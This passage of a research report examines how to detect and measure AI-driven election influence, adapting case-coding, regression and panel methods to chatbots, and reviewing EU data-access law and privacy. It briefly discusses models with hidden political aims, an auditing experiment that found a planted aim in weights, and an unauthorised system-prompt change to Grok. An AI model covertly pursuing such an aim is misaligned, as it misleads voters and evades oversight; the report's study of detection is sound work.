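| Case coding | A bounded act that somebody intended | Holds | Holds only if somebody ordered the slant | Mostly fails |
| Archival confirmation | Records survive and eventually open | Holds if somebody keeps the logs | Records may survive, but usually stay closed | No document need mention the aim |
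| Cross-national regression | Many separate elections, some of them untouched | Holds in part | Fails for a worldwide product | Fails for a worldwide product |
| Exposure panel | A known list of sources | Holds once a platform identifies the accounts | The source is known, but not which answers are slanted | The same, and nobody knows which subject to check |

### Acts and intentions

Case coding carries over well to operators. A group that uses ChatGPT to write posts for fake accounts has a purpose, a start date and usually an end date, much like a party that took secret money in 1969. AI makes such campaigns cheaper, but a state's campaign could still meet Levin's rule that an intervention must carry a significant cost, because Levin also counts potential costs.

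Researchers are already coding recent cases in this way. *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research* (Greene, 2025) describes a team that looked for foreign interference in every election held in 2024 and had so far found evidence of foreign actions against roughly a quarter of them. In the period PEIG covers, the two great powers intervened in about one election in nine. The higher share for 2024 doesn't show that interference has become more common, because Greene's team counts interference by any state and includes attempts to undermine trust in the voting process.

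The team also had trouble with attribution, which Greene considers reliable in only a few, mostly Western countries. During South Africa's 2024 election, for example, deepfake videos spread claims that the vote was manipulated, but nobody knows who made them. The team counts a case as foreign interference only if a state or state-linked group is behind it, so it can't count one like this until somebody identifies who was responsible.

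A slanted chatbot fits the method only when somebody caused the slant on purpose. The instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa fits because it was a discrete act. A slant that emerges from months of training has no obvious date, and perhaps nobody intended it. For that kind of slant, it makes more sense to record the model version, the period when it was in use and its measured lean on a topic.

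The same approach is the best available for a model with its own aim, because its answers alone would look no different from those of a model with an accidental slant. A coder should leave the intent blank unless somebody finds evidence of it inside the model or in its training data.

### Archives that delete themselves

Levin could read a memorandum decades after it was written because somebody had filed it. AI companies often hold more detailed records than the CIA did, but they may not keep them. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and an investigator becomes suspicious on day 40, the best evidence of who ran a campaign may be gone.

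AI could also reduce the number of human witnesses. Levin relied partly on former officials and on Mitrokhin's smuggled notes, and a campaign that needs three people instead of 300 has far fewer potential defectors. The operations OpenAI has exposed so far still had staff who wrote reports to their bosses, which is one reason we know so much about them.

For a slanted product, the relevant files belong to a company, and companies don't routinely declassify their records as governments do. Legislators can sometimes force the release of documents. In January 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives published the European Commission's full decision to fine X, which it said it had obtained by subpoena. But politicians choose such documents to make a point. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, call the redactions inconsistent and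 object to the committee's description of the decision as secret censorship.

If a model had developed an aim by itself, there might be no memo about it. The evidence would be in the model's weights and training data. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment found a planted aim by examining these. If a company deletes an old model's weights, investigators can no longer study the model this way.

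### When every country gets the same system

Levin's regression needs elections without an intervention for comparison. Some still exist because operators choose their targets, but there may be fewer as campaigns become cheaper.

If a chatbot launches worldwide, researchers have no places without it to use for comparison. In a regression, the variable for the chatbot would equal 1 in every election after the launch, so researchers could not separate its effect from anything else that changed everywhere at the same time. If incumbents did 3 points worse after the launch, the cause might be the chatbot or a worldwide rise in prices.

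Researchers could try to detect the chatbot's influence by comparing elections in countries where few people use it with elections in countries where many do. Suppose it favours incumbents and persuades a net 2 in every 100 users to switch to them. If 5% of voters consult it in one group of countries and 15% in another, incumbents should do 0.2 percentage points better in the second group (0.02 × 0.10). If election results vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about 3,500 elections in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Levin counted only 937 competitive national elections in 55 years. Countries where many people use chatbots also differ from others in wealth and education, and comparing more elections would not remove this confounding.

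A left-leaning chatbot may help the government in one country and the opposition in another, so researchers have to work out which party it favours in each. Elections held under the same model version are also not independent tests of it. If 20 elections are held under one version and 20 under its replacement, any other global change between the two periods affects all 20 later elections, so the comparison is closer to having two observations than 40.

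A better comparison is between users of the same system. Technology companies often run A/B tests, in which they give a new version to some randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Researchers have asked platforms for data from these tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. If a provider tested a new model during a campaign, researchers could survey consenting users of both versions after the vote. They would need about 9,800 people with each version to detect a difference of 2 points, and a popular chatbot has more than enough users.

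An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so it misses the effect of any slant they share. It will also underestimate a slant's effect if users of one version pass on what they learned to users of the other. To measure the full effect of a slant, the provider would need to give some users a version without it, which requires knowing what the slant is.

### Panels without a list

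The method that Eady and colleagues used on Twitter would work for AI-run accounts if a platform identified them and published a list, as Twitter did with the Russian accounts.

The source of a chatbot's answer is obvious, but there is no list of slanted answers. Researchers would have to recruit people willing to share their conversations and then judge the answers one by one. Some people would probably agree, since 160 volunteers let an extension question ChatGPT through their accounts before the 2026 midterms. But if 8% of people use chatbots for election information, a panel as large as the one in the Twitter study, which had 1,496 people, would include only about 120 of them.

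If a model had a hidden aim, researchers would not know which conversations to examine. But they could save the panel's conversations and search them if someone later discovered the aim.

### A coding sheet for AI cases

Lai and colleagues point out that most work on known influence operations consists of unsystematised case studies, which makes it hard to establish what was normal before generative AI. A shared coding sheet would help. The one below, written for this report, adapts PEIG's rules. Nobody has tested whether two coders would fill it in the same way.

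The sheet drops PEIG's requirements for a foreign state, a particular election and a significant cost. To include a case, a coder needs either evidence of a deliberate act or a slant measured against a stated baseline. "Exposure" means the number of voters who encountered the material, so views and followers don't count. A blank means unknown, not zero, whereas Levin's regression has to treat an election with no recorded intervention as having had none.

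PEIG sets a minimum standard of evidence, whereas the sheet grades it:

- **A:** original records that independent people have inspected
- **B:** an admission by the organisation responsible
- **C:** an account by a provider, platform or government of records that outsiders can't inspect
- **D:** patterns visible from outside, such as matching posts or the results of an audit

A motive gets no grade at all.

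| Field | Romania, 2024 | Grok, May 2025 | Comments on US data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | TikTok's feed | Grok on X, with a system prompt altered on 14 May | ChatGPT, used to write comments for X |
| Operator | | An unnamed person who could change the system prompt | Probably staff of a private Chinese technology company |
| Intent | To promote Georgescu, at least for some of those involved | To make Grok give a specific response on a political topic | To spread criticism of data centres among Americans |
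| What was hidden | Who paid some promoters, and that some videos were political advertising | The instruction | Who wrote the comments, and that they used AI |
| Grade of evidence | C for the coordination and payments | B for the altered prompt, C for the claim that nobody authorised it | C |
| Exposure (voters) | | | |
| Estimated effect on votes | | | |

The operator field is blank for Romania because several people or groups acted there, and investigators have not established whether anyone directed them all. Giving each act its own entry would be better. Bogdan Peșchir would then appear as the sender of the $381,000 in TikTok payments, while the operator behind the 27,217 fake accounts would stay blank. PEIG can treat a whole election as one entry because it covers only two possible interveners.

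None of these three cases would qualify for PEIG, because there is no adequate evidence that a foreign state directed the Romanian campaign, and the other two did not target a particular election. The sheet can include them only because its rules are looser, so its cases have less in common and an average effect across them would mean little. The sheet is more useful for tracking what investigators know about each case and adding new evidence as it emerges.

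### The missing records

Five kinds of records would help fill the blanks:

| Record | What it would allow | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of models and system prompts | Matching a change in answers to a change by the provider | None |
| Archived outputs | Measuring the slant of a system that has since changed | None if auditors asked the questions |
| Usage totals | Estimating how many people asked about an election, where and when | Very little, with protection |
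| Lists of identified accounts | Counting who received their posts | Some, including real users listed by mistake |
| Retained logs | Identifying operators, and seeing what particular users were told | A great deal |

A record of versions should cover everything that affects a model's answers, including content filters and search tools. Dai and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had caused the rise in GPT-4.1's refusals in 2025, and a dated list of changes might have shown this. Researchers could also retest an old model if its provider had kept the weights, but they would need the web pages it found at the time, because its search tool would now return different ones.

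A provider can publish usage totals and still protect individuals by adding a random number to each total, a technique called differential privacy. The size of these numbers depends on a privacy setting, ε. In a common version for simple counts, their standard deviation is √2 / ε, or about 14 if ε is 0.1. A county where 12,000 people asked about the election might then appear as 12,011, which is accurate enough for research. A village where three people asked might appear as 15 or −8, which would reveal little about whether a particular resident was one of them. Each new set of totals about the same people reveals a little more, so a provider that publishes weekly has to add more noise or accept weaker protection.

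### What European law gives researchers

The main legal route to such records is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain that it applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with a threshold of 45 million users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and Article 40(4) covers internal data. Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, but the regulator in the country where the company is based (Ireland, for most platforms) makes the decision.

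The route to internal data opened in October 2025 and had produced very little by the following autumn. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained any data at that point. Bruns wrote on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any application. That month, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) described the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as already using this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries, but the group's own page, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, mentions only a request.

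One of the rejected applications concerned the Romanian election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the team applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok, and asked for posts with certain hashtags or from certain accounts, user-reported content, and internal moderation guidelines. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points.

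Some of the faults were the team's own, such as failing to prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Another objection was that they had not justified the data and time periods well enough, which is harder for any outsider to do. *The Great Data Standoff*, which both researchers also worked on, explains that applicants must specify the data they want without knowing what a platform has. The rules try to solve this by requiring platforms to publish data catalogues, but Bruns calls those published so far "underdeveloped and highly superficial".

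The TikTok data should still exist, because the Commission's order to preserve it was still in force in January 2026, according to Agerpres. This data is the closest thing to an archive in the Romanian case, but so far only the Commission and TikTok can use it.

Access to public data is older but has also met resistance. According to Marsh and Seiling's account of the Commission's decision, X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' applications in May 2024 and had three employees working on them part-time. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It also ruled that X may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts.

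The obstacles vary between platforms. X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to another conference report by Bruns. Even approved researchers may get poor data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The European Commission has also made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researchers' access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*).

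### Are chatbots covered?

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot the Commission designated under the Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission classified it as a search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply. OpenAI's new duties, including giving researchers access to data, therefore begin in January 2027, too late to help anyone study the 2026 American midterms as they happened. Research under the Act must also contribute to understanding risks in the EU, though the researchers can work anywhere.

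The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. It is unclear how far the duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of its search engine. This matters for detecting slant because slant from training can affect answers whether or not the chatbot searches.

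The right to public data will be of limited use here because chatbot conversations are private. Researchers who want to know how many Europeans asked ChatGPT about an election will probably need the route to internal data. Providers whose chatbots are not part of any designated service have no duties under Article 40.

Designated companies must also publish yearly assessments of the risks their services create. In its 2026 assessment, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform. To estimate what share of TikTok videos are AI-made, we would also need the total number of videos and the labelling system's error rates. Scott and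 Jahangir stress that these reports don't show whether companies are keeping users safe.

### The AI Act and intent

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used" to sway an election or referendum, or how individuals vote. *Recital 62* excludes tools that voters are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign.

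The word "intended" limits what the rule can do about covert influence. The rule could cover a chatbot that a party builds to win over voters, but a general-purpose chatbot with an accidental slant has no such intended use. An operator who secretly builds a persuasion system does intend to influence people, but is unlikely to follow the rule.

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records could preserve the evidence investigators need, but the duty doesn't apply to election systems until 2 December 2027. The original date was August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 12 also has no provision for giving researchers the logs.

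Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. This duty has applied to newer systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems that were on the market before August since 2 December. At best, the marks identify content as AI-generated, but they don't identify the person who used the system.

### Outside European law

Elsewhere, researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to release, and platforms have restricted access. Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to access (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

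AI companies publish some useful material. OpenAI's threat reports provide most of what we know about operators who use ChatGPT, and after the incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Anthropic's figures on how often Americans discuss elections with Claude are a simple example of usage totals. But each company decides what to publish and can stop at any time.

The United States has also lost some of its capacity to investigate. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. The Defense Department had already cancelled the Minerva Initiative, which funded national security research. Greene warns that these closures, together with proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, could leave the country unable to see what foreign operators are doing. Universities have cut back too. In 2024 Stanford scaled down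 its Internet Observatory, which had studied influence operations and election rumours.

The closures make attribution depend more on the companies. A government office can combine a platform's evidence with intelligence from other sources, and a university team can check a company's findings with no product of its own to protect. OpenAI's investigators see only what happens on OpenAI's systems and what is public.

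### Privacy and the power to monitor

Conversations with chatbots can reveal a person's health, debts and political opinions, which is a good reason not to share them freely. *The Great Data Standoff* mentions Cambridge Analytica, the scandal in which private actors used Facebook data to profile and target voters. Data showing who is open to persuasion would be as useful to a campaign as to a researcher.

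Platforms have used this danger to argue against access in general, but the argument is weak for public posts. Marsh and Seiling point out that X withheld data from researchers while selling it to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month.

Governments could misuse access too. If officials could see which users had asked a chatbot about a protest or an opposition candidate, they would have a list of possible dissidents. Even a list of suspicious accounts could be dangerous, because a government could use it to dismiss genuine opponents as foreign agents. Most of the #CG11 accounts that TikTok examined in Romania belonged to real people who supported Georgescu. Greene wants much more research on influence operations but accepts that there are legitimate concerns about the government's role.

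Even the least sensitive records would help a great deal. Providers could publish dated model versions and system prompts, and auditors could archive the answers to their own questions, without revealing anything about users. A published system prompt may help people get around a chatbot's safeguards, but these records would make changes in slant much easier to detect and explain. Usage totals with added noise would then show roughly how many people a slant could have reached.

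Individual logs need much stricter rules. Providers could preserve them for a fixed period around an election and let independent researchers use secure computers to analyse conversations from users who consent, without giving copies to any government. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, which brings back selection bias. Covert operators would not consent, so identifying them would still require an investigation by the provider or a court order based on specific evidence.
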